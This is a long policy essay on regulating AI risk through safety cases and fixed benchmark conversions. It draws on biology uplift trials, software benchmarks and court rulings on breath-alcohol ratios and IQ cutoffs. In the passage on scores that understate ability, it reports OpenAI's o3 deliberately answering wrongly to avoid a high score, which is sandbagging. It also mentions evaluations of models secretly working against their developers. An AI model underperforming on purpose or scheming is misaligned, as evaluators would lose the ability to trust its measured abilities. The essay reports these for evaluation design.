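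According to Yu and colleagues, Dobbe holds that AI failures emerge from complicated interactions between people and technology, so multiplying the probabilities of separate failures may be inappropriate. Yu and colleagues reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same problem but still use rough probabilities to find the largest risks, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This seems right, but it supports using numbers as one part of an assessment, not letting a number decide the outcome.

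AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

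People who write an argument for their own project usually want it to succeed. Under OpenAI's proposal, another team member therefore writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the case, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report.

The proposal only indirectly supports assessing deployments separately, because it covers reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is more directly relevant. It describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and before it is released to the public. At each stage, the company considers whether the combined protections are adequate for the model's abilities and for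 what it can access.

### The cost of separate assessments

Separate assessments take a lot of work. Anthropic expects that a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long, and someone has to check it as well as write it. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months, which is equivalent to two years of work by one person. The team would study one kind of risk, that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it.

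A large developer has the resources for separate assessments of its most important models, but it isn't clear what should count as a deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. It focuses on developers of the most advanced systems and leaves out companies that build products on top of them. If each of those products needed its own safety case, a popular model could require thousands. Evaluators could save work by grouping similar products, but they would then be assessing a typical product in each group, and a company with an unusual product could raise the same objection that it raises to a fixed conversion.

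Safety cases are also hard to compare. Suppose one company argues that criminals can't access its model, and another argues that its model is too weak to help them. A regulator might find both arguments convincing and still not know which model is riskier. It might also accept a weak argument and later reject a stronger one because different officials read them, which is the kind of inconsistency Dawes's formulas removed.

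*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates to deal with some of these difficulties. The templates set out standard types of claim, argument and evidence, so a company doesn't have to start from nothing and a reviewer can more easily notice what is missing. But they don't specify how strong the evidence must be. A regulator that fixed the required strength in advance for every template, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of false applicants pass the vetting, would be moving back towards a general rule.

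### When conditions change

A separate assessment is accurate only while the conditions it describes hold. According to the same work on templates, the risks from an AI system can shift when someone trains it further, connects it to other software, or uses it in a new context. For example, a company might assess a chatbot in March and let it run code in April. A conversion based only on the benchmark score could also miss the change in risk, because the score stays the same if the bare model hasn't changed. But a conversion that assumes attackers have full access to the model, as in SaferAI's cyber work, is less vulnerable because it doesn't rely on the company's restrictions.

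A company can also be wrong about its conditions from the start. In 2026 AI laboratories found that some test environments they had believed to be isolated were not, including one at OpenAI that Singh describes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Running a model only on computers with no outside connection had seemed close to Meehl's broken leg, a fact about one case that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. An evaluator should therefore ask whether anyone has seriously tried to break the isolation, rather than accept a network diagram.

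Supporters of separate assessments reply that an assessment should continue after the model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. It proposes giving a model to a few users first, monitoring what happens, and pausing or withdrawing it if problems appear. The company can then turn those problems into new tests before giving more people access.

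Monitoring has an advantage over a benchmark because it covers real conversations, and can cover a great many of them. In the earlier example, a model gave a harmful answer to one query in 10,000, which a benchmark of 520 prompts would usually have missed. A company that monitored a million queries would expect about 100 harmful answers. However, users would already have received those answers, and the company would learn of them only if its monitoring detected them as harmful. The company may also see someone ask for a piece of code but never find out that they used it to attack a hospital.

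Companies can also reassess their models on a schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. The second commitment may matter more because AISI found open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, so a claim that criminals can't get the same abilities elsewhere could become false before the next review. It would be safer to name in advance the events that could undermine a safety case and reassess as soon as one happens.

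None of this works well for a developer that publishes its model's weights. It can't monitor what people do with their copies, add new safeguards to them, or take them back. Its assessment has to cover every user and every setting from the beginning, so assessing the deployment is hardly different from assessing the model.

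## How well benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model

A fixed conversion makes sense only if people can generally achieve more with a model that has a higher benchmark score. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict a later outcome. If a benchmark has low predictive validity, a regulator has little reason to prefer a figure based on the score to a company's own evidence. The regulator should then give the figure little weight, even as a default or as one piece of evidence among many.

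The most thorough studies of whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model are in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But nobody knew whether o3 could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

### Beginners in a laboratory

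The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial that summer to find out, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could not use AI models. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use such models.

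The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and get cells to produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

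Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

The models may have helped with cell culture (growing cells). In the group with models, 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with success rates of 80% and 63%. But this comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so random assignment no longer fully protects it from bias.

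The main result is only weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group finished. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. The actual rate without models was much lower, so they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

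Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimate that AI models make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74, which would mean that AI models reduce success by about a quarter, and 2.62. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at least a little. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

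They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. The same people did all the tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones, so these results aren't independent. They do suggest that models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished within eight weeks.

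The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and let participants do the steps separately instead of as one project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age, in a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. It compared beginners who could use models with beginners who had only the internet, on questions from eight sets of tasks. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the troubleshooting questions on which o3 did well, the average score was 28% with models and 5% without. On a test about human pathogens,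 it was 41% with models and 10% without.

Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, not of the success rates. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds without models = 5% / 95% ≈ 0.053

odds with models = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

success rate with models = 0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 18%

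A person with a model is therefore about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly, not more than four times. The difference between the measures matters much more at higher success rates. If half the people without models succeeded, multiplying their odds by 4.16 would raise the success rate to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase "4.16 times more accurate" shortly after describing the Active Site trial. A reader who compared that number with Active Site's 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates, would overestimate the gap between the trials.

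The evidence from the eight sets of tasks is also limited because few people took part. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each.

Models made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design task. People without models scored 58% on average and people with models 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because models would have helped most with finding the published paper that explains the relevant method, and the organisers had already given everyone that paper. They aren't certain, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they're right, a conversion that experts based on attackers with no good sources would overstate the uplift for attackers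 who already had the right paper.

### From computer tasks to laboratory work

An evaluator might have predicted the laboratory results by assuming that models would multiply the odds of success by 4.16, as they did in the computer trial. Without models, 6.6% of people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, so the evaluator would have predicted that about 23% would do so with models, or 17 people, but only four did. For cell culture, the evaluator would have predicted 84%, but the actual figure was 69%. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a gain on computer tasks will be as large in the laboratory. The trials don't show how much to reduce it, though, because they used different people and tasks, and the laboratory estimates are very uncertain.

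The input to a benchmark conversion is usually the score of the model alone, which can also differ from what people score with its help. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model scored 49% by itself, but beginners with access to models scored 25%. Some of them presumably ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55–61% by themselves on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice what beginners scored with older models. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, beginners with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants found questions from that benchmark posted in full online, so the beginners' score may be too high.

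A fixed conversion can account for a constant gap between benchmark scores and what people achieve. If beginners always got half as much out of a model as its score suggested, experts could build that into the conversion, and it would be right for every company. A fixed conversion has a problem when the gap varies between models, users or tools, because the same score can then correspond to different real-world results. Whether the gap varies depends on what causes it.

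### Why models didn't help more in the laboratory

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. If hands-on skill is the barrier, even much stronger models with better benchmark scores won't lead to many more successes in the laboratory.

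But the cell culture result doesn't fit well. More than half of the beginners without models completed the task, though experts had expected them to find it difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

Beginners may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models had no images of what had gone wrong. But beginners who used a model more weren't more successful at cell culture, so more practice with prompts might not have helped much.

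A later analysis points to a simpler cause, that the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examines the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before joining them. Choosing the pieces requires no hands-on skill.

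Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 requested the right pieces and 12 made the correct plasmids. This original count made it look as if the other 44 had failed at the hands-on work, but many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and another four were using the wrong method to join them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

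The 41% may be too optimistic, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, if the main barrier was a mistake that models made on a computer task, a benchmark with more such tasks might have predicted the trial's disappointing result. If newer models no longer make that mistake, as the SecureBio and RAND researchers report of models from 2026, a conversion fitted to the 2025 trial would underestimate the newer models' uplift.

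Laboratory robots could also change how a benchmark score relates to what people achieve. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write code for a liquid-handling robot, among other tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a real robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high successfully assembled DNA. Three experiments are few, and no beginners took part. But someone with a robot needs less manual skill, so the same score could mean more uplift for them than for someone working by hand. A fixed conversion that leaves out this deployment condition will be wrong for one of these users.

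### Software and medicine

Software developers can compare a benchmark with real decisions much more easily than biologists can. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real problems in software projects, and automatic tests check their solutions. A solution can pass the tests and still be hard to read or maintain. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass.

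If that share were the same for all models, a fixed conversion could halve the score. But if one model solved 60% of the tasks with code that maintainers would nearly always accept, and another solved 70% with code they would accept half the time, the lower-scoring model would produce more solutions that maintainers would accept. Attackers may not care whether code is readable, so a conversion should not apply the same discount to hacking benchmarks.

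Rankings can also change between two tests meant to measure the same ability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked teams on a public test and then on a hidden one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, based on 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, based on 13.

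The second figure is very uncertain, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is firmer and more encouraging for benchmarks, because teams that did well on the public test usually did well on the hidden one. But their scores were 11.3 points lower on average on the hidden test, so the public test predicted their ranking better than their scores. As with Dawes's formulas, a good ranking doesn't guarantee good risk figures. The hidden test also didn't measure how well the teams' work would perform in a real factory.

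A widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own validation. A later study found that it missed 67% of cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this among 28 cases that illustrate the gap between benchmarks and usefulness. Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, so their collection shows how tests can mislead but not how often they do.

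The hospitals could discover the problem because they eventually learned which patients had sepsis. An AI regulator rarely learns the outcomes, so it could rely for years on a conversion that was just as wrong.

### Scores that understate ability

So far, most errors in predicting a model's usefulness from benchmark scores have been overestimates. Scores can also underestimate usefulness, which matters more to a regulator who worries about missing a dangerous model.

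Some of these errors come from the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Overly strict grading on another benchmark led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Sometimes the model lacks a tool that any real user would give it, and adding the tool often improves performance by more than 10%. A model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it, although an attacker might get it to comply. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly because too high a score would count against it.

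The same benchmark can understate a model's ability and overstate its readiness for use. Kirgis and colleagues examined records of agents helping airline customers on τ-Bench, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the best agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50%. In the same records, Kirgis and colleagues also found failures that the scores did not reflect and that could be disastrous with real customers.

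A test's format can also limit how well models perform. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning DNA experiments, lets a model respond only once. A scientist would normally tell the model which materials were available, report what went wrong, and ask for a new plan. *BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges this limitation, and also that it didn't test whether models improve laboratory results.

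LabBench, a benchmark by the company Gamow Labs, tests how well AI agents choose the next experiment when given real laboratory records. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report that the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that agents had knowledge they weren't using. Whether the score understates what people can achieve with the model depends on who uses it. An experienced biologist might supply the hint without thinking, but a beginner wouldn't know what to say, so 41% may be a fair measure of the help available to a beginner.

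A regulator can deal with a scoring bug by correcting the score, but the LabBench result suggests that even a correct score could mean more risk when the users are experts. Evidence that the users are experts would then be case-specific evidence for a higher risk estimate.

### How quickly trials go out of date

The models in the Active Site trial changed during the trial. It began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Participants got GPT-5 in August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and warn against using them to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

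No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. Using the 2025 result to argue that a 2026 model is safe assumes that the newer model has no important new abilities, which is what a trial is supposed to test.

The closest recent study is small and didn't involve laboratory work. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material uplift, citing the small sample and one extreme result.

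That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody in the study worked without a model. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can suggest whether releasing Beam would make matters worse for people who already have Kimi K3, but not what either model adds to an internet search. With ten people in each group, the study could miss even a fairly large difference between the models. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

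Benchmarks go out of date too. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent improvements are concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A rise of five percentage points on an old benchmark might therefore matter much more now than two years ago, but a fixed conversion would count both rises the same.

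### Predictions recorded before the result

The best way to validate a conversion is to record its prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, evaluators can explain any result afterwards. Someone who expected a large effect in the Active Site trial could blame the participants' prompts, and someone who expected none could point to tacit knowledge.

For that trial, the Forecasting Research Institute did collect predictions in advance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks:

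| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with models would succeed, but only four did. The forecasters may have been less wrong about the relative benefit of models than about how many people would finish. They predicted an increase from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, which is within the range of 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task.

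Virologists did worst and superforecasters best, but the groups were too small to be certain of this. If the pattern holds, evaluators who ask only specialists to estimate a conversion, as Murray and colleagues did with cybersecurity experts, may be choosing the wrong people.

The forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, even though they were predicting the result of one particular trial rather than applying a general formula to a benchmark score. An official who assesses a single deployment has to make the same kind of prediction and usually never learns the result, so this failure isn't an argument for replacing conversions with case-by-case judgement.

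After learning the result, the survey's median forecaster expected that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size could show that the 2026 forecast was far too low, but it would be too small to confirm the forecast. If 5% of people succeeded without models, researchers would need roughly 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 7%, but only about 50 in each group to detect an increase to 25%.

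Evaluators could get more information from the same number of people by also predicting results on the intermediate steps. Many people completed these steps, so a trial can measure differences in them more accurately. Evaluators could also include an old model and a new one in the same trial. A conversion has to predict how results change with the benchmark score, and a trial that only compares one generation of models with no model can't measure that change.

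It would help to decide in advance what counts as failure. Patel and colleagues do this for their claim that agent benchmarks don't generalise well. They propose testing it in three ways: holding back some of a benchmark's tasks, moving from one kind of equipment to another, and rewording the tasks without changing their meaning. They promise to publish their claim as refuted if the rankings stay nearly the same, with a correlation of at least 0.85, in two of the three tests. A regulator could similarly promise to review its conversion if a trial's success rate fell outside a range published beforehand.

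Even a successful prediction of this kind would validate only the part of a conversion that links scores to what people achieve in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. For 2028, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% when they learned the trial's result. They put the risk at 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only roughly double the risk of an outbreak, and no trial can check that expectation.

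## How courts have treated fixed conversions

A breath-alcohol test uses a fixed conversion to estimate blood alcohol from breath alcohol. Scientists can check this conversion by also testing the driver's blood, whereas nobody can yet check a benchmark conversion against the harm it predicts. Scientists know that the breath-test conversion is at least slightly wrong for most people, and American courts have had to decide when a driver may tell a jury about the error.

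### The breath-alcohol ratio

A breath machine measures alcohol in air from the lungs, but drink-driving limits began as limits on alcohol in the blood. American machines convert between the two with a fixed ratio of 2,100 to 1, which treats 2,100 millilitres of breath as containing the same amount of alcohol as one millilitre of blood. The usual American limit of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood therefore corresponds to 0.08 grams per 210 litres of breath.

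People's true ratios differ, and one person's ratio can change with body temperature, breathing and the time since the last drink. Anyone who knew a driver's true ratio could correct the reading:

alcohol in blood = breath reading × true ratio / 2,100

If a driver's true ratio is 1,800, a reading of 0.08 means 0.069 in the blood, which is under the limit. If it's 2,382, the same reading means 0.091.

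In *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol and its importance*, Jones and Cowan (2020) analysed a study in which 100 employees of the Texas Department of Public Safety drank whiskey, then gave breath and blood samples. The average blood–breath ratio was 2,382, and individual ratios ranged from 2,125 to 2,765. All were above the standard ratio of 2,100, which therefore underestimated everyone's blood alcohol.

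These volunteers were healthy, and the researchers sampled them only once their breath alcohol was falling. While the body is still absorbing alcohol, the ratio tends to be below 2,100, so a driver stopped soon after a last drink has a stronger argument that the fixed ratio overstates their blood alcohol. But the volunteers blew for as long as they could, while arrested drivers tend to blow for the shortest time the machine accepts, which lowers the reading.

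The scientists who chose the ratio meant it to favour drivers. According to *People v. McNeal* (California Supreme Court, 2009), Robert Borkenstein, who invented the breathalyser, said that researchers chose 2,100 over the more accurate 2,300 so that tests would almost never overstate blood alcohol. But experts in earlier cases had described ratios as low as 1,550, at which a reading of 0.08 would mean a blood alcohol level of only 0.059.

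An AI regulator would probably err in the opposite direction. A criminal court tries hard not to convict innocent people, so it can accept a ratio that underestimates most drivers' blood alcohol. A regulator worried about a rare disaster would rather overestimate a model's risk than underestimate it. With a conversion set that way, most companies could truthfully say that their figure was too high, whereas few drivers can. Refusing to hear the companies' evidence would therefore leave many more errors uncorrected than refusing to hear drivers'.

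Britain protects drivers with unusual blood-to-breath alcohol ratios by prosecuting only well above the legal limit, without hearing evidence about individual ratios. When it introduced its current kind of breath test in 1983, the government assumed a ratio of 2,300 and converted the existing blood limit of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres into a breath limit of 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. According to Jones and Cowan, prosecutions start only at 40 micrograms. A driver with that reading would have less than 80 milligrams in the blood only if their true ratio were below 2,000. An AI regulator could similarly act only on scores well above its threshold. It would wrongly burden fewer companies, but would take no action against dangerous models that scored just above the threshold.

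### Two offences in California

California has two drink-driving offences, and its courts treat evidence about the ratio differently in each. The older one, driving under the influence of alcohol, requires proof that drinking had impaired the driver. In 1969 legislators added a presumption that anyone with 0.10% alcohol in the blood was under the influence. Drivers could still escape conviction by raising doubts about whether they were impaired, so in 1981 legislators created the second offence, driving with 0.10% or more, which requires no proof of impairment. They lowered the figure to 0.08% in 1989.

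Both offences at first referred only to blood, so prosecutors had to convert every breath reading. In the 1980s, judges let drivers show that their own ratio was unusual by giving blood and breath samples together over a period of time. Later judges noticed that, because a person's ratio varies, a laboratory measurement might not match the ratio on the night of the arrest. They also let experts testify that ratios vary in general. A company's evidence can also fail to match the time in question, since an audit of its vetting in March doesn't establish who could use the model in January.

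California's legislators then amended the law so that the alcohol level "shall be based upon" grams per 100 millilitres of blood or grams per 210 litres of breath. A legislative committee had complained that attacks on the breath-to-blood ratio led to expensive and time-consuming hearings. Kaplow's argument for rules over standards relies on the same kind of expense.

The California Supreme Court's *People v. Bransford* (1994) concerned two drivers convicted of the newer offence. Donald Bransford's breath reading was 0.09%, so his blood would have been under the limit if his true ratio was below about 1,867. The court ruled that he couldn't use evidence about his ratio. It interpreted the new wording as also prohibiting driving with a certain amount of alcohol in the breath, so the ratio was irrelevant because the reading no longer had to be converted.

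The two drivers objected that this created a conclusive presumption about their blood. The court answered by quoting a Washington case: "The statute does not presume, it defines." Under a conclusive presumption, the court would have treated their blood alcohol as proven and refused to hear evidence against it, whereas the definition leaves blood alcohol out of the offence. A driver with an unusual ratio loses either way, but the distinction affects what counts as a mistake. If the offence is a breath reading of 0.08%, convicting someone with 0.069% in the blood isn't a legal error.

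Drivers could still argue that the machine was unreliable or that the officer had used it wrongly, because the accuracy of the reading mattered under the new definition.

Justice Joyce Kennard dissented. She thought "shall be based upon" described an inference from breath to blood, which a driver should be able to rebut. Courts also normally read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and prosecutors had charged both men with having alcohol in their blood, not their breath. She would have overturned Bransford's conviction because his reading was close to the limit. The jury had acquitted him of driving under the influence, so his conviction depended only on that reading.

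Timmie McNeal's case, 15 years later, was about the older offence. An officer saw him drive through two red lights, and his breath readings were 0.10%. If a driver tests at 0.08% or more within three hours of driving, the jury may presume that he was under the influence. McNeal wanted an expert to testify about the ratio to rebut that presumption.

The California Supreme Court held that drivers charged with the older offence can use such evidence. That offence requires impairment, and the breath reading is only evidence of it. A jury that relies on the reading makes two inferences, first from breath alcohol to blood alcohol and then from blood alcohol to impairment. A driver with a low blood-to-breath ratio can challenge the first inference, and one who tolerates alcohol well or did well in the roadside sobriety tests can challenge the second.

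The court added that a driver can't use his own ratio to deny the fact that triggers the presumption, because the law fixes the ratio for that purpose. So McNeal could argue that his blood alcohol was probably 0.07% and that the jury should therefore not infer that he was impaired, but he couldn't argue that this kept the presumption from applying. The judge would still tell the jury about the presumption.

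An AI regulator could adopt the same arrangement. For example, a rule could convert scores to uplift at a fixed rate and presume that a model is dangerous if its uplift is ten percentage points or more. A company couldn't use its own conversion to dispute whether the presumption applied, but it could use the reasons behind that conversion as evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

### General evidence about a particular driver

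A lower court had said that McNeal could use evidence about his own ratio but not about how much ratios vary in the population. The California Supreme Court allowed both. It considered evidence of variation relevant, though less directly, because if ratios vary, the standard one may be wrong for McNeal.

That reasoning works better in a criminal trial than in a risk assessment. A jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so a driver may need to show only that the conversion could easily be wrong. A regulator who wants the best estimate of a model's uplift can't lower that estimate just because some deployments are below average, since others are above it. To justify a lower estimate, a company needs some reason to think its own deployment is below average.

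McNeal lost anyway, because the court thought the expert's testimony wouldn't have changed the verdict. McNeal had slurred his speech, leaned on his car for support and failed every sobriety test he tried. The jury had convicted him of driving under the influence but couldn't agree on whether he was over the limit. That outcome was almost the reverse of Bransford's, and it shows that a jury can treat the proxy and the harm as separate questions.

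In *People v. Vangelder* (2013), a California Supreme Court case, the driver Terry Vangelder challenged breath-alcohol machines in general. His expert witness, the physiologist Michael Hlastala, testified that even a perfectly working machine doesn't simply measure the alcohol in air from deep in the lungs, as its designers assumed. Hlastala said that the breath also exchanges alcohol with the lining of the airways, so the amount that reaches the machine depends partly on how a person breathes.

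The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this evidence from the charge of being over the limit. Vangelder could still present evidence that the particular machines had malfunctioned or were improperly calibrated, or that alcohol left in his mouth had contaminated the sample. Hlastala didn't claim that any of the machines was faulty, and he had no opinion on whether Vangelder's reading of 0.08% was too high or too low.

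Vangelder's blood tests suggest that the fixed ratio was too low for him. A sample taken about 15 minutes after the breath test contained 0.087–0.088% alcohol, which implies a ratio of roughly 2,300. A valid general criticism of a test therefore may not help the person who makes it. Similarly, an AI company might prove that a hacking benchmark is a poor guide to real attacks, but its own model could still be more dangerous than the conversion implied.

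Courts elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. The UNC School of Government, which trains public officials in North Carolina, describes a 1995 case in which a chemist would have testified that a driver's blood-to-breath ratio was 1,722 to 1, which would have put his blood alcohol 18% below his breath reading. The courts excluded the testimony because North Carolina also defines its limit in terms of breath. Courts in Arizona and Vermont have rejected challenges based on Hlastala's theory.

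North Carolina law addresses some of the variation by requiring two breath readings within 0.02 of each other and letting prosecutors use only the lower one to prove the alcohol level. An AI evaluator worried about measurement error could similarly repeat a benchmark. If the evaluator feared that a model was hiding its abilities, the higher score would be the more cautious choice.

### IQ scores and the death penalty

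The US Supreme Court has been less willing to let a state rely on a number alone in death penalty cases. In 2002 it held that states can't execute people with intellectual disabilities. Florida defined such a disability partly as an IQ score at least two standard deviations below average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15, so the cutoff was 70. *Eighth Amendment Leading Case*, a commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how Florida's courts applied this cutoff rigidly, so a prisoner who scored 71 couldn't present evidence about how well he coped with everyday life.

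In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's fixed IQ cutoff for intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible IQ scores between 71 and 80. The court found that Florida was wrong to treat the score as final when experts would consider other evidence, and to ignore the score's measurement error. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the court, as quoted in The New York Times.

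Test designers describe this error with a standard error of measurement, which indicates how much a person's score would vary for reasons other than ability. Someone who scores 71 might therefore have a true score of 68. Under the ruling in Hall's case, a prisoner whose score is within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence of disability. The court didn't declare Hall disabled, and it left the cutoff in place for people whose scores are far above it.

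Benchmark scores also have a margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% under the safeguards for red teams came from only 50 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. They probably weren't fully independent, since the test repeated ten operations five times each, so the true range may be wider. A regulator with a strict 70% threshold would treat a model that scored 68% differently from one that scored 72% on the basis of noise.

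The regulator could follow Hall's case and hear other evidence only when a score is close to the threshold. That would limit the number of hearings but correct only some of the errors. A company with strict vetting and a score of 95% may present much less risk than the conversion implies, even if the score is perfectly precise.

### Several scores for one person

In December 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of Joseph Smith, a prisoner on death row in Alabama who had scored 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78 on IQ tests. All five scores are above Alabama's cutoff of 70, but the margin of error for the lowest extended down to 69. A federal court had called it a close case, considered his school records and his ability to cope with daily life, and found him intellectually disabled.

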